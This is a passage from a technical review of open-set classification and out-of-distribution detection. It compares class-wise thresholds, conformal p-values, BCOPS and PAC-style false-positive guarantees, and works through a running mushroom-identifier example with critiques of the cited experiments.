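| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| Easy set | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| Hard set | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 2.28 |

Chance adds a little to every figure, because the test set has only 50 images per class. A true rate of 80% measured on 50 images has a standard error of nearly 6 points, which alone would give a coefficient of variation of about 0.07.

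Rabinowitz and colleagues also sorted the classes by closed-set accuracy and drew separate OSCR curves for the best and worst tenths. As the threshold rose, GHOST lost about as many correct classifications in the worst tenth as in the best. Softmax lost them slowly in the best tenth and much faster in the worst. At overall false-positive rates below 10%, GHOST did better on the worst tenth of classes than most other methods did on the best tenth.

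GHOST is a better score overall, which explains part of its advantage in the table. Keeping 95% of closed-set accuracy on the OpenImage-O test required a false-positive rate of 17% with GHOST and 39% with softmax. At a false-positive rate of 10%, softmax therefore rejects many more known inputs, which lowers the mean and raises the coefficient. A comparison at equal average accuracy would separate the two effects.

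The results for DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network, suggest that GHOST has an equalising effect that does not depend on recognising more known inputs overall. On this network, GHOST never beat both simple scores on area under the OSCR curve. With the easy set, its area was 0.61, against 0.63 for softmax and 0.64 for the maximum logit. Yet its coefficient of variation was still the lowest, at 0.38 against 0.59 and 0.51.

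Rabinowitz and colleagues link the weak result to the assumption in GHOST's name, that each feature follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution within a class. A statistical test rejected normality for 8.3% of DenseNet's distributions and 2.8% of MAE-H's, and they advise developers to run this test before adopting the method. The test doesn't look like a good guide, because Swin-T had the fewest rejections (0.6%) but gained 0.03 in AUROC over softmax on NINCO, the same as DenseNet, while MAE-H gained 0.08. They also make too little of MAE-H's 2.8%, which amounts to some 36,000 real departures from normality among 1.28 million distributions, since the test used a correction (Holm's) meant to keep the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. GHOST evidently works on MAE-H even though the assumption isn't strictly true.

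The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate for each class, but its collages of the most confident mistakes show which known classes some unknown inputs were mistaken for. In two collections of scenes, the "unknown" images in the collages seem to show a known class. In NINCO, which excludes known objects, the images only have backgrounds similar to those of the known class.

### A threshold for each best class

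Guarrera and colleagues left the score alone and changed the thresholds. Their 2021 method works with any score and doesn't need access to the inside of the network:

1. The developer runs the classifier on labelled examples of the known classes and sorts them into groups by best class.
2. Within each group, the developer finds the score that 95% of the examples reach. This is the threshold τₖ for class *k*.
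3. For a new input, the classifier finds the best class and accepts the input if its score reaches that class's threshold.

They compared this with a single threshold that keeps 95% of all known inputs. The unknown inputs came from up to 19 collections, including fish, fruit, cartoons and textures. The results for the maximum logit were as follows, with acceptance measured separately in each best-class group:

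| Known classes | Number of classes | Lowest acceptance, one threshold | Lowest acceptance, class-wise | Average false-positive rate, one threshold | Average false-positive rate, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.2% | 94.9% | 39% | 42% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.8% | 93.9% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.9% | 90.0% | 57% | 65% |

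(The CIFAR rows are for one of the two networks tested on each dataset.) A single threshold could do far worse with other scores. With one score, from a model that learns the outline of the known data, the threshold accepted about 95% of inputs overall but only 0.8% in one traffic-sign group, so a car using it would have treated nearly every sign in that group as unknown.

Guarrera and colleagues call the increase in false positives slight and well worth it. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where the average rose by 3 points, though it rose by 7 with photographs of fish. On ImageNet the average rose by 8 points, so the classifier assigned a known class to eight more of every hundred unknown images. The paper doesn't treat this as a drawback of having many classes, and the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell on CIFAR-100.

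The acceptance figures need more caution. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across the ten groups was 1.89 percentage points with one threshold and 0.03 with class-wise thresholds. If a classifier truly accepts 95% of a class, and a tester measures this on 1,000 new images, chance alone produces a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points, more than twenty times the reported spread. The ImageNet figures are just as implausible for a test on new images. With 50 images per class, a classifier that accepts 95% of each class would accept all 50 images in about 77 of the thousand classes (0.95⁵⁰ is 7.7%). But the highest acceptance in the results for class-wise thresholds is 94.9%.

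The paper recommends choosing thresholds on a separate validation set but doesn't say which images it used for these results. The numbers make sense only if it chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, or nearly the same. In that case each threshold must keep 95% of its group, rounded down to a whole number of images, and the 90.0% on ImageNet probably comes from a group of ten, of which the threshold keeps nine. On new images, the lowest of a thousand classes would be at around 82% even with perfect thresholds, and thresholds estimated from 50 images each are far from perfect.

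This affects the comparison of false positives less, because the unknown images weren't used to set these thresholds. The evidence that a single threshold produces unequal rates across classes also holds, since rates as low as 72.9% and 75.9% are hard to attribute to chance. The experiment can't show how equal the classes would be in use.

Another test in the paper has a similar weakness. Guarrera and colleagues shifted the single threshold at random, to imitate a poor choice of validation images, and found that the shifted threshold often let through more unknown inputs than the class-wise thresholds did. But they did not shift the class-wise thresholds, even though a poor sample would disturb those more, since each depends on far fewer images.

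### Equal rejections, unequal false names

Class-wise thresholds of this kind equalise false rejections. They take no account of unknown inputs, so they don't equalise false positives, and they may make them less equal than before. Suppose the developer of the new identifier replaces its single threshold with one per species and tests both versions on 1,000 unknown mushrooms:

| | One threshold | One per species |
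|---|---|---|
| Chanterelles rejected | 3% | 5% |
| Fly agarics rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Death caps rejected | 30% | 5% |
| Unknown mushrooms accepted as chanterelles | 40 | 30 |
| Unknown mushrooms accepted as fly agarics | 10 | 15 |
| Unknown mushrooms accepted as death caps | 5 | 45 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 5.5% | 9% |

Real death caps score low in this identifier, so the threshold that keeps 95% of them is low enough for many unknown mushrooms to pass. The death cap's per-class false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 4.5%, while the chanterelle's falls from 4% to 3%. The lower chanterelle rate happens to help foragers, but if chanterelles had been the low-scoring species, the same procedure would have produced more false chanterelles.

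The number of false positives added by lowering a class's threshold also depends on how many unknown inputs have that class as their best class. If almost none do, a developer can lower the threshold and add almost no false positives. This may be why the average false-positive rate rose on ImageNet and fell on CIFAR-100.

Unknown inputs can be spread very unevenly across classes. When Guarrera and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-100, most of the photographs had the same highest-scoring class. That class's threshold then determines almost the whole false-positive rate for the collection. The researchers take this as another reason for class-wise thresholds, and it is a good reason to treat classes separately. But they would set that class's threshold using only the scores of its own members. Limiting how many house numbers are accepted as members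 of the class would require using unknown inputs as well.

### When the mix of classes changes

The main purpose of the 2021 method was to make a classifier robust to label shift, when the known classes become more or less common but their members look the same as before. If *f*ₖ is the share of class *k*'s members that the classifier rejects and *m*ₖ is the class's share of the known inputs, then

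$$\text{overall false-rejection rate} = \sum_k m_k f_k$$

Label shift changes how common each class is (*m*ₖ) but not its false-positive rate (*f*ₖ). With the single threshold, the identifier rejects 5% of known mushrooms in a wood with 8,000 chanterelles, 900 fly agarics and 100 death caps. It rejects 20% in a wood with only 80 chanterelles and the same numbers of the other two species. If every *f*ₖ were 5%, the overall rate would be 5% in any wood.

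Guarrera and colleagues simulated changes in the class mix by drawing it at random many times. For CIFAR-10, the single threshold produced overall false-rejection rates that differed from the intended 5% by about one percentage point. They argue that this difference matters because most inputs are known, so one point can mean many extra false alarms. In a second simulation, which over-represented each class by a random factor of up to ten, the class-wise rates barely changed, though this was almost certain in advance if the thresholds came from the same images.

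The method also groups the examples by best class, and the best class is sometimes wrong. This makes the protection approximate. Take 900 fly agarics and 100 death caps, and suppose the identifier gets ten of each the wrong way round. The fly agaric group then contains 890 fly agarics and 10 death caps, and the death cap group 90 death caps and 10 fly agarics. Each threshold rejects 5% of its group, and misnamed photographs tend to have low scores:

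| | Rejected as best class fly agaric | Rejected as best class death cap | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 fly agarics | 38 | 4 | 42 (4.7%) |
| 100 death caps | 7 | 1 | 8 (8%) |
| Both | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The groups have equal rates, but the species don't. In a wood with 900 death caps and 100 fly agarics, the identifier would reject 7.7% of them. The gap grows with the number of confusions, so the protection is weakest for classifiers that often mix up their known classes. (Eleven of the 50 rejections are of misnamed photographs, so some of these errors are useful ones.)

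An attacker could also change the mix on purpose. If the developer sends every rejected photograph to an expert, an attacker who knows that the identifier rejects 30% of death caps can submit thousands of genuine ones and overwhelm the expert with false alarms. Guarrera and colleagues warn that operators may respond by making the system less sensitive, which lets more unknown inputs through. Class-wise thresholds reduce the share of these photographs that are rejected from 30% to about 5%. That figure holds only for ordinary photographs of death caps, and an attacker can pick ones taken from odd angles, which are nearly always rejected. The paper tests random changes in the mix but includes no experiment with an attacker.

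Guarrera and colleagues name rare classes as a limitation and leave the problem to future work, along with changes in how the members of a class look. If a class has 20 calibration photographs, 5% of them is one photograph, so a single blurred or mislabelled example can move the threshold a long way. Real collections often have many rare classes as well as many common ones.

### Thresholds tested on new studies

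An experiment on mouse tissue avoids the problem of testing on the calibration data. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a network to label every pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy tissue or one of several known kinds of lesion, to help pathologists notice when a drug candidate damages the liver. The unknown inputs were dying single cells and faults in slide preparation, neither of which appeared in training. The images came from 44 animal studies, and the test used only studies that had supplied no images for training or calibration.

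Their score is the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the best class, which takes into account how the features vary and how they vary together. Healthy tissue and the different lesions had very different distributions of this score. A single threshold that kept 99% of all calibration pixels suited healthy tissue, which it almost never rejected, but it turned away a large part of the known lesions. So they set a threshold for each best class, as Guarrera and colleagues had done. On the test studies the two schemes gave these results, averaged over five training runs:

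| | One threshold | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesions rejected as unknown | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| Known lesions given another lesion's name | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Unknown findings named as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Unknown findings named as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

As with the death caps, the class-wise version correctly names many more known lesions but wrongly names 15 times as many unknown findings. Graf and colleagues prefer it because known lesions are likely to be more common than unknown ones. By the figures in the table, it makes fewer mistakes in total unless unknown findings cover more than about two and a half times as much tissue as known lesions.

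The difference isn't entirely due to the class thresholds, though. For each scheme, Graf and colleagues chose the share of calibration pixels to keep by minimizing false alarms on healthy tissue, while allowing the system to call at most 0.25% of lesions in the validation images healthy. The chosen shares were 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the class thresholds, so the class thresholds were also more lenient. The validation images contained no unknown findings, so they couldn't take into account how many of these would be misnamed.

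The class thresholds rejected 0.4% of the calibration pixels in each group, but 3.6% of the known lesions in the new studies. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first is based on the best class and the second on the true class. The ninefold difference still suggests that a false-rejection rate can change considerably when the data come from somewhere else. Some of the change in this project came from healthy liver cells that had used up their stored sugar. These cells look different from most of the healthy training examples, and the system marked some of them as unknown. Class-wise thresholds don't help with this, because the appearance of the class has changed, not its frequency.

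The last row of the table is the false-positive rate for the healthy class, the only class for which a false positive does harm here. A pathologist will look again at anything marked as a lesion, known or unknown, but may pass over tissue marked as healthy. The two thresholding schemes hardly differ on this rate, given how much it varied between training runs. The choice of score mattered much more. With the maximum softmax probability, the system called 30% of the unknown findings healthy under either scheme, while the rate with the Mahalanobis distance was low. That low rate may not extend to other rare lesions, because the test contained only 78 marked regions of unknown findings, of two kinds.

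### Grouping by something other than the class

A developer can also set thresholds for groups that have nothing to do with the classes. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and then name it. They found that a known object's score depends on the size of its box and on whether the box touches the edge of the picture. Their method, PLUM, therefore sorts boxes into up to eight groups by these two properties. It removes any remaining trend with size and compares each new box with known boxes from its own group. If *n* is the number of such reference boxes, the rank of a box is

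$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference boxes that score no higher}}{n + 1}$$

and the detector rejects the box if its rank is at most 5%. This amounts to a separate threshold for each group. Unlike the best class, the size of a box and its contact with the edge are plain facts when the decision is made, so the detector can't sort a box into the wrong group by misnaming the object.

On BDD100K, a collection of street scenes, a single threshold meant to reject 5% of known objects rejected between 0.0% and 36.6% of them, depending on the group. With PLUM, the range was 2.6% to 5.8%. Lee and colleagues took the reference boxes from the training pictures and measured these rates on pictures the detector hadn't seen, so the improvement isn't a by-product of testing on the same data. Both properties mattered, since grouping by size alone still left one group with a rate of 36.2%.

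Grouping also improved the separation of known from unknown objects. On PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, it raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. Lee and colleagues explain the effect with an artificial example. Known objects have distances around 10 in small boxes and around 0 in large boxes, with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects have distances 2 higher for each size. If a known and an unknown object have the same box size, the unknown one has the larger distance 92% of the time. Without groups, half of all such pairs mix the two sizes. The object in the small box then always has the larger distance, so the unknown object is ranked correctly only half the time. AUROC therefore drops to the average of 92% and 50%, or 71%.

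Groups can't help PLUM reject unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. PLUM accepted a zebra that looked like a horse, both with and without groups. It did reject a giraffe that the detector had labeled a horse with 96% confidence, giving it a rank of 0.2%.

Small groups have the same problem as rare classes. The lowest possible rank is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 reference boxes. Two groups on BDD100K had only 68 and 97, so at that limit PLUM never rejects a box in either, however strange its contents.

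In one case, with another detector, Deformable DETR, grouping made the separation worse, and AUROC on BDD100K fell from 0.958 to 0.944. Only 2.7% of the known objects there touched the edge of the picture, compared with about a third of the unknown ones, so touching the edge suggested that an object might be unknown. PLUM lost that information because it compared edge boxes only with other edge boxes.

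An input's highest-scoring class can also suggest that the input is unfamiliar. In the mushroom test, death cap scored highest for 10% of the unknown photographs but only about 1% of the known ones, so an input that looks most like a death cap deserves more suspicion than one that looks most like a chanterelle. Thresholds that equalise false rejections don't account for this difference, and in the example they made death cap the easiest label to get. To reduce false death caps, a developer would have to raise that threshold again, which would make the identifier reject more real ones.

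## What can be guaranteed about each class's error rate

PLUM ranks a new box among known boxes of its own group, and this rank is an example of a conformal p-value. A developer who computes such a p-value for each class can limit how often the classifier rejects members of that class, whatever network and score the classifier uses. Limiting false positives is harder because it always requires some knowledge of the unknown inputs.

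### Ranking a new input among known ones

Suppose the developer has *n* calibration photographs of death caps, and a score *s*ₖ(*x*) for how well a photograph fits class *k*, here the death cap. Any score will do if the developer fixed it without using these photographs. The conformal p-value of a new photograph is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_k(x_i) \le s_k(x)\}|}{n+1}$$

The identifier rules out "death cap" if this value is at most α, the largest false-rejection rate the developer will accept.

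To see why this works, suppose the new photograph does show a death cap. Assume also that it is exchangeable with the calibration photographs, which means that every order of the *n* + 1 photographs is equally likely. If the developer lines them up from the lowest score to the highest, the new one is equally likely to stand in any of the *n* + 1 places. Its p-value is its place divided by *n* + 1, so the identifier rules out the right name only if the photograph stands in one of the first α(*n* + 1) places, rounded down:

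$$P(p_k \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

(Ties can only raise the p-value, so the limit still holds with them.)

As with PLUM's groups, the lowest possible value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 5% requires at least 19 calibration examples of the class:

| Calibration death caps | Lowest possible p-value | Places that lead to rejection | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
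| 18 | 5.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 1 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5 | 5.0% |

With 18 examples, the identifier can never rule out "death cap", even for a photograph of a boot. The guarantee holds only because the identifier rejects nothing. With 19 examples, it rules out the name if the photograph scores below all 19.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A set of unusually clear photographs gives a strict threshold that rejects more death caps than intended. About 14% of possible sets of 19 independent examples lead to a false-rejection rate above 10%, compared with about 2% of sets of 100.

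Exchangeability holds if the old and new photographs are independent draws from the same source. It fails if the developer photographed the calibration mushrooms in a studio and foragers use their phones in the rain. It probably failed in the mouse-liver experiment too, where the test images came from new studies. Label shift does no harm, however, because the argument involves only death caps and doesn't depend on how common chanterelles are.

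The identifier repeats the calculation for each species and returns the names it hasn't ruled out. This prediction set may hold one name, several or none, and an empty set means "unknown". A death cap can get an empty set only if the identifier has ruled out "death cap", so the limit on false rejections applies to each class separately. Confusions between species weakened the limit when thresholds were set for each best class, but they don't weaken it here, because the identifier ranks every death cap among death caps. If it must print one name from a set of several, it may still print the wrong one.

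### An average guarantee and one for each class

Many conformal methods pool the calibration examples of all classes and use one threshold. They guarantee marginal coverage, which means that the prediction set contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over all inputs. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard goal. The three-species identifier that rejected 5% of known mushrooms overall, but 30% of death caps, would meet a marginal coverage target of 95%.

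*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) gives a real example from a two-class collection of molecules. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.6%, but coverage of the smaller class was only 77.1%. Since the larger class made up 76% of the test molecules, its coverage must have been about 95%. The study's software also had a rule that added the most likely class to any empty set. This raised average coverage to 93.0% but removed the answer "unknown", so a developer who wants rejection has to check that their software doesn't do this by default.

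A guarantee for each class requires enough examples of each, which is difficult when many classes are rare. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise, a guarantee on macro-coverage, which is the average of the classes' coverages with each class weighted equally. The identifier's coverages of 97%, 80% and 70% give a macro-coverage of 82%, so it would fail a macro target of 95%. But meeting that target doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every class. With three species, one could have a false-rejection rate of 15% if the classifier never rejects the other two. With a hundred classes, the classifier could reject every member of five if it never rejects members of the rest.

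A class with no calibration examples has nothing to rank a new input against. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tests thresholds for such classes and reports their results separately from those of classes that kept their data, since a pooled figure could hide gains for one group that came from making the other worse. It also compares methods only at equal set size, because any method can raise coverage by including more classes in its sets.

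### BCOPS and the empty set

The limit on false rejections holds for any score, but the score determines how many unknown inputs get an empty set. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, propose a method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), that learns its score from the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. They model these inputs as a mixture of the known classes and one outlier class:

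$$f_{\text{test}}(x) = \sum_k \pi_k f_k(x) + \pi_U\, e(x)$$

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the density of class *k*, which measures how common inputs like *x* are within that class, and *e*(*x*) is the corresponding density for unknown inputs. The shares πₖ and π_U may differ from those in the training data, and *e* may be any density. Only the known classes' densities *f*ₖ have to stay the same.

Among all rules that keep the right name for at least 1 − α of each class, the best one puts the fewest wrong names in the sets. Guan and Tibshirani show that it ranks inputs by

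$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

This value is low for photographs that are common in the new batch but rare among known death caps. The densities are hard to estimate directly, so BCOPS uses an ordinary classifier instead:

1. It splits the labelled examples and the unlabelled batch into two halves each.
2. For each class, it trains a two-way classifier on the first halves to tell the class's examples from the batch. The output estimates *v*ₖ. It does the same with the second halves.
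3. It scores each photograph in the batch with the classifier trained on the other half, and ranks it among the known examples in the photograph's own half to get a p-value.
4. It puts in the set every class whose p-value is high enough.

(The printed rule keeps a class whose p-value equals the cut-off, so a limit of 5% requires 39 examples of the class in each half instead of 19.)

In a simulation, Guan and Tibshirani generated two classes that differ in one of ten features, and outliers that are unusual in another. The outliers resemble the slimy mushroom, whose only odd feature doesn't help to separate the known species. With α at 5%, three scores gave these results:

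| Score | Coverage of the two classes | Known inputs whose set held only the right name | Outliers with an empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density within the class | 96% and 97% | 57% | 46% |
| Density relative to the known classes | 94% and 95% | 94% | 20% |
| BCOPS | 96% and 97% | 95% | 84% |

All three have the same guarantee and nearly equal coverage, but the share of outliers given at least one class label ranges from 16% to 80%.

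Guan and Tibshirani also trained the method on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten digits. BCOPS was best at rejecting the new digits, 6 to 9, but the score that compares known classes with one another did slightly better on 0 to 5.

Their largest test used about 180,000 training records of network connections, each either normal or one of two kinds of attack. About 3.5% of the test data were other kinds of attack that didn't appear in training. An ordinary random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, labelled 99.999% of the familiar connections correctly but called more than half of the new attacks normal. BCOPS gave an empty set to 97.3% of the new attacks and still labelled 99.941% of the familiar connections correctly. It used an α of only 0.05%. Its rule requires 3,999 examples of a class in each half for a limit that strict, and few datasets have that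 many.

#### Estimating how many unknown inputs get a name

Guan and Tibshirani chose that α by estimating, without any labelled outliers, the share of unknown inputs that get an empty set. Suppose foragers submit 10,000 photographs, and BCOPS returns an empty set for 1,900. The developer estimates that 6,000 show chanterelles, 1,500 fly agarics and 500 death caps, and knows from labelled examples that 4% of each species get an empty set. The known species then account for 320 of the empty sets, and the 2,000 unknown mushrooms for the other 1,580. In symbols, with *N* as the size of the batch, *N*_∅ as the number of empty sets and γₖ as the share of class *k* that gets one:

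$$\hat\gamma = \frac{N_\emptyset - \sum_k N \hat\pi_k \hat\gamma_k}{N\,(1 - \sum_k \hat\pi_k)} = \frac{1{,}900 - 320}{2{,}000} = 79\%$$

The remaining 420 unknown mushrooms got at least one name, so the overall false-positive rate is 21%. The same subtraction could give a rate for one class, although Guan and Tibshirani report only totals. If "chanterelle" appears in 6,060 sets and 5,760 of those are for known species, the other 300 are for unknown mushrooms, and the false-positive rate for that name is 15%.

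The estimated rejection rate depends on the estimated shares of the known species. To estimate the share of chanterelles, the method looks for a region of typical chanterelles where unknown inputs never occur. If the region holds 80% of all chanterelles and no other known species, and 48% of the batch falls inside it, chanterelles make up 0.48/0.8, or 60%, of the batch. If 200 look-alikes also fall inside, the estimate rises to 62.5%. The developer then undercounts the unknown mushrooms by 250 and believes that 90% of them got an empty set, when the true figure is still 79%. The look-alikes that BCOPS is least likely to reject therefore also inflate its estimated rejection rate. Guan and Tibshirani prove that the estimated shares approach the true ones as the data grow, but only if no unknown inputs fall in such regions. On the digits, the estimates matched the actual rates reasonably well.

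#### Wrong labels in the training data

De Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, tested BCOPS with some training labels replaced at random. They used two simulated datasets and the handwritten digits, with a coverage target of 95%. In the simulation with two classes, coverage stayed stable up to about 40% noise. In the other two experiments, average coverage almost never fell below the target. But in all three, the share of outliers given an empty prediction set dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise, then recovered at higher levels.

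The ranks suggest why. Suppose that 10 of 100 calibration death caps are really fly agarics. They fit the death cap badly, so they take the ten lowest places. With α at 5%, the identifier rules out "death cap" only for photographs that score below the fifth-lowest example, which is itself a fly agaric. Nearly every real death cap keeps its name, but so do more than half of all fly agarics, along with any unknown species that fits no worse. De Farias and de Castro likewise suspect that BCOPS was putting most of the classes in its sets. A developer who checked only coverage would not notice the problem. (For the two experiments with more than two classes they report coverage averaged over classes, so they don't show whether each class kept its guarantee.)

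### Why no bound covers every unknown input

BCOPS rejected nearly all the new attacks, but conformal sets can reject far fewer unfamiliar inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies them to the spectra of supernovae and other short-lived events in the sky, with one threshold for all classes. At an α of 10%, 77.5% of the spectra from outside the known classes got a set containing exactly one class, compared with 89% of the familiar spectra. At an α of 20%, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra got an empty set, but this setting allows the sets for one in five familiar spectra to omit the correct class.

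A better score might improve those figures, but no score can guarantee a low false-positive rate for every kind of unknown input. Let *P*ₖ be the distribution of inputs from class *k*, and *Q* the distribution of some kind of unknown input. Their total-variation distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs:

$$d = \sup_A |P_k(A) - Q(A)|$$

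The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Now let *A*ₖ be the set of inputs that the classifier accepts as class *k*. If it accepts members of the class with probability at least 1 − α, then *P*ₖ(*A*ₖ) ≥ 1 − α. The two probabilities of *A*ₖ can't differ by more than *d*, so

$$Q(A_k) \ge P_k(A_k) - d \ge 1 - \alpha - d$$

Suppose the identifier accepts 95% of chanterelles, and photographs of false chanterelles are at a distance of 0.3 from photographs of real ones. It must then accept at least 65% of the false chanterelles as chanterelles. To keep that rate at 1%, the distance would have to be at least 0.94. These limits hold for any network, score or amount of training data.

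Any test that decides which of two distributions an observation came from errs with probability at least (1 − *d*)/2, as *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) notes in one of its proofs. For a classifier, the false-rejection rate of class *k* and the false-positive rate on *Q* therefore add up to at least 1 − *d*.

An unknown input belongs to no known class but can look exactly like a member of one. If a known and an unknown species differ only under the microscope, the distance between their photographs is near zero, and an identifier that accepts 95% of the known species must also accept about 95% of the unknown one. Therefore, no bound below 1 − α holds for every kind of unknown input.

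The relevant distance is between the classifier's representations of the inputs. A score computed only from the logits can lose differences that are present in the photograph, as with the slimy mushroom, and better features can recover them. If the photograph doesn't show the difference, the forager has to supply more information, such as a picture of the gills.

A low false-positive rate in a test is evidence about the kinds of unknown input included in that test. Extending the result to other kinds requires an assumption. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that such assumptions are critical but papers often leave them implicit.

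Terminology can also make a guarantee look stronger than it is. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) claim "Provable Control of False Positive Rate" for a detector that uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in the training data. Their false positives are familiar inputs that the detector flags, which this report calls false rejections. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold to balance false rejections against missed unfamiliar inputs would require unfamiliar examples. If the generative model is poor, the detector misses more unfamiliar inputs even though the guarantee still holds.

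### What a sample of unknown inputs adds

The most direct extra knowledge is a set of labelled examples of the inputs to reject. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes a classifier that reports only some of its classes and limits the expected share of its reports that are wrong. If the chanterelle is the only class it may report, this limits *w*ₖ, the share of "chanterelle" labels that are wrong. But the calibration data must include the excluded classes, so the limit doesn't cover a poisonous species missing from that data.

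Unlabelled inputs from the place of use are easier to collect. *Novelty Detection* (Scott and Blanchard) and its longer version (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) assume a sample of known inputs and an unlabelled sample that may contain novelties. They show how to approach the best possible detector for a fixed false-rejection rate, whatever the novelties look like. The best detector may still have a high false-positive rate, and the two samples alone aren't enough to determine that rate.

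*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) also assumes a known upper bound on the share of unknown inputs in the unlabelled sample. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects, where biologists may be able to estimate how many specimens will belong to new species. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and means that the guaranteed rate holds, up to a small error, with a chosen probability.

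Let *g*₀(θ) be the share of known inputs that score at least θ, and *g*ₘ(θ) the same share for the mixed sample. The mixed sample consists of known and unknown inputs, so

$$g_m(\theta) = (1-\pi_U)\,g_0(\theta) + \pi_U\,\text{FPR}(\theta)$$

and therefore

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{g_m(\theta) - (1-\pi_U)\,g_0(\theta)}{\pi_U}$$

Suppose 20% of the foragers' photographs show unknown species, and a threshold accepts 95% of known mushrooms and 77% of the foragers' photographs. The false-positive rate is then (0.77 − 0.8 × 0.95)/0.2, or 5%. Calculating it doesn't require identifying which photographs show unknown species. The algorithm computes this estimate at every threshold and picks the most lenient one whose estimate is within a target *q*.

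The estimate is sensitive to chance, because the formula divides by π_U. If luck moves the 77% to 78%, the estimated false-positive rate doubles to 10%. To ensure with probability 1 − δ that the true rate is at most *q* + ε, the developer needs two samples of at least this size, one known and one mixed:

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi_U}{\pi_U}\right)^2$$

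With *q* and ε both at 5%, the guarantee is a false-positive rate of at most 10%. These are the sizes it requires at 95% confidence:

| Share of unknown inputs | Examples needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 2% | 8.6 million |

The formula can require far more examples than the algorithm needs. One simulation used 100 examples in each sample, with half of the mixed examples unknown and a target of 98%. The algorithm rejected 97% of unknown inputs on average. The formula would have required about 7,000 examples to guarantee the rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. But the algorithm can still do badly with small samples. With 100 examples and 1% of the mixed ones unknown, it rejected only 71% of unknown inputs.

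The same mixed sample is consistent with different shares of unknown inputs, each implying a different false-positive rate. If 25% of the photographs showed unknown species instead of 20%, the same acceptance figures would imply a false-positive rate of 23%. A developer who is unsure of the share should therefore use the higher figure. Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the share is overestimated, provided that unknown inputs are no more likely than known ones to pass any threshold. However, overestimating also causes more false rejections. On six standard datasets, overestimates of up to one percentage point increased rejections of unknown inputs by 1 to 5 points and false rejections by 1 to 34 points. An underestimate is dangerous because a share of 18% would make the estimated false-positive rate in the example negative, and the algorithm would choose a more lenient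 threshold.

The known part of the mixed sample must also match the known sample. Suppose the developer collects known mushrooms in the wood with 8,000 chanterelles, but the foragers visit the one with 80, where a single threshold accepts only 80% of known mushrooms. The true false-positive rate is still 5%, but the threshold accepts 65% of the foragers' photographs, so the formula gives an estimate of −55%. BCOPS, unlike this method, allows for such a change in the mix.

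The guarantee limits the overall false-positive rate, and therefore each class's rate too, because the per-class rates add up to the overall rate. If the identifier accepts at most 10% of unknown mushrooms, it can't call more than 10% of them chanterelles. For a stricter limit on chanterelles, a developer could bound rate (b) by applying the method only to photographs whose best class is the chanterelle. This would require a large enough sample of those photographs and a bound on the share of unknown species among them.

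Future unknown inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their share may change. Liu and colleagues warn that this rules out adversarial settings, where someone chooses inputs to fool the classifier. It would also rule out using the classifier in a new wood with different poisonous species. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) repeat in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, a longer version of the work, that no algorithm gives such guarantees under general assumptions.

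### New classes that arrive as before

A mushroom club that labels every specimen its members bring in has a different kind of evidence, a growing collection in which some species appear only once. Xie and colleagues assume that the next specimen is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so new species keep appearing at a rate that can be estimated from the collection.

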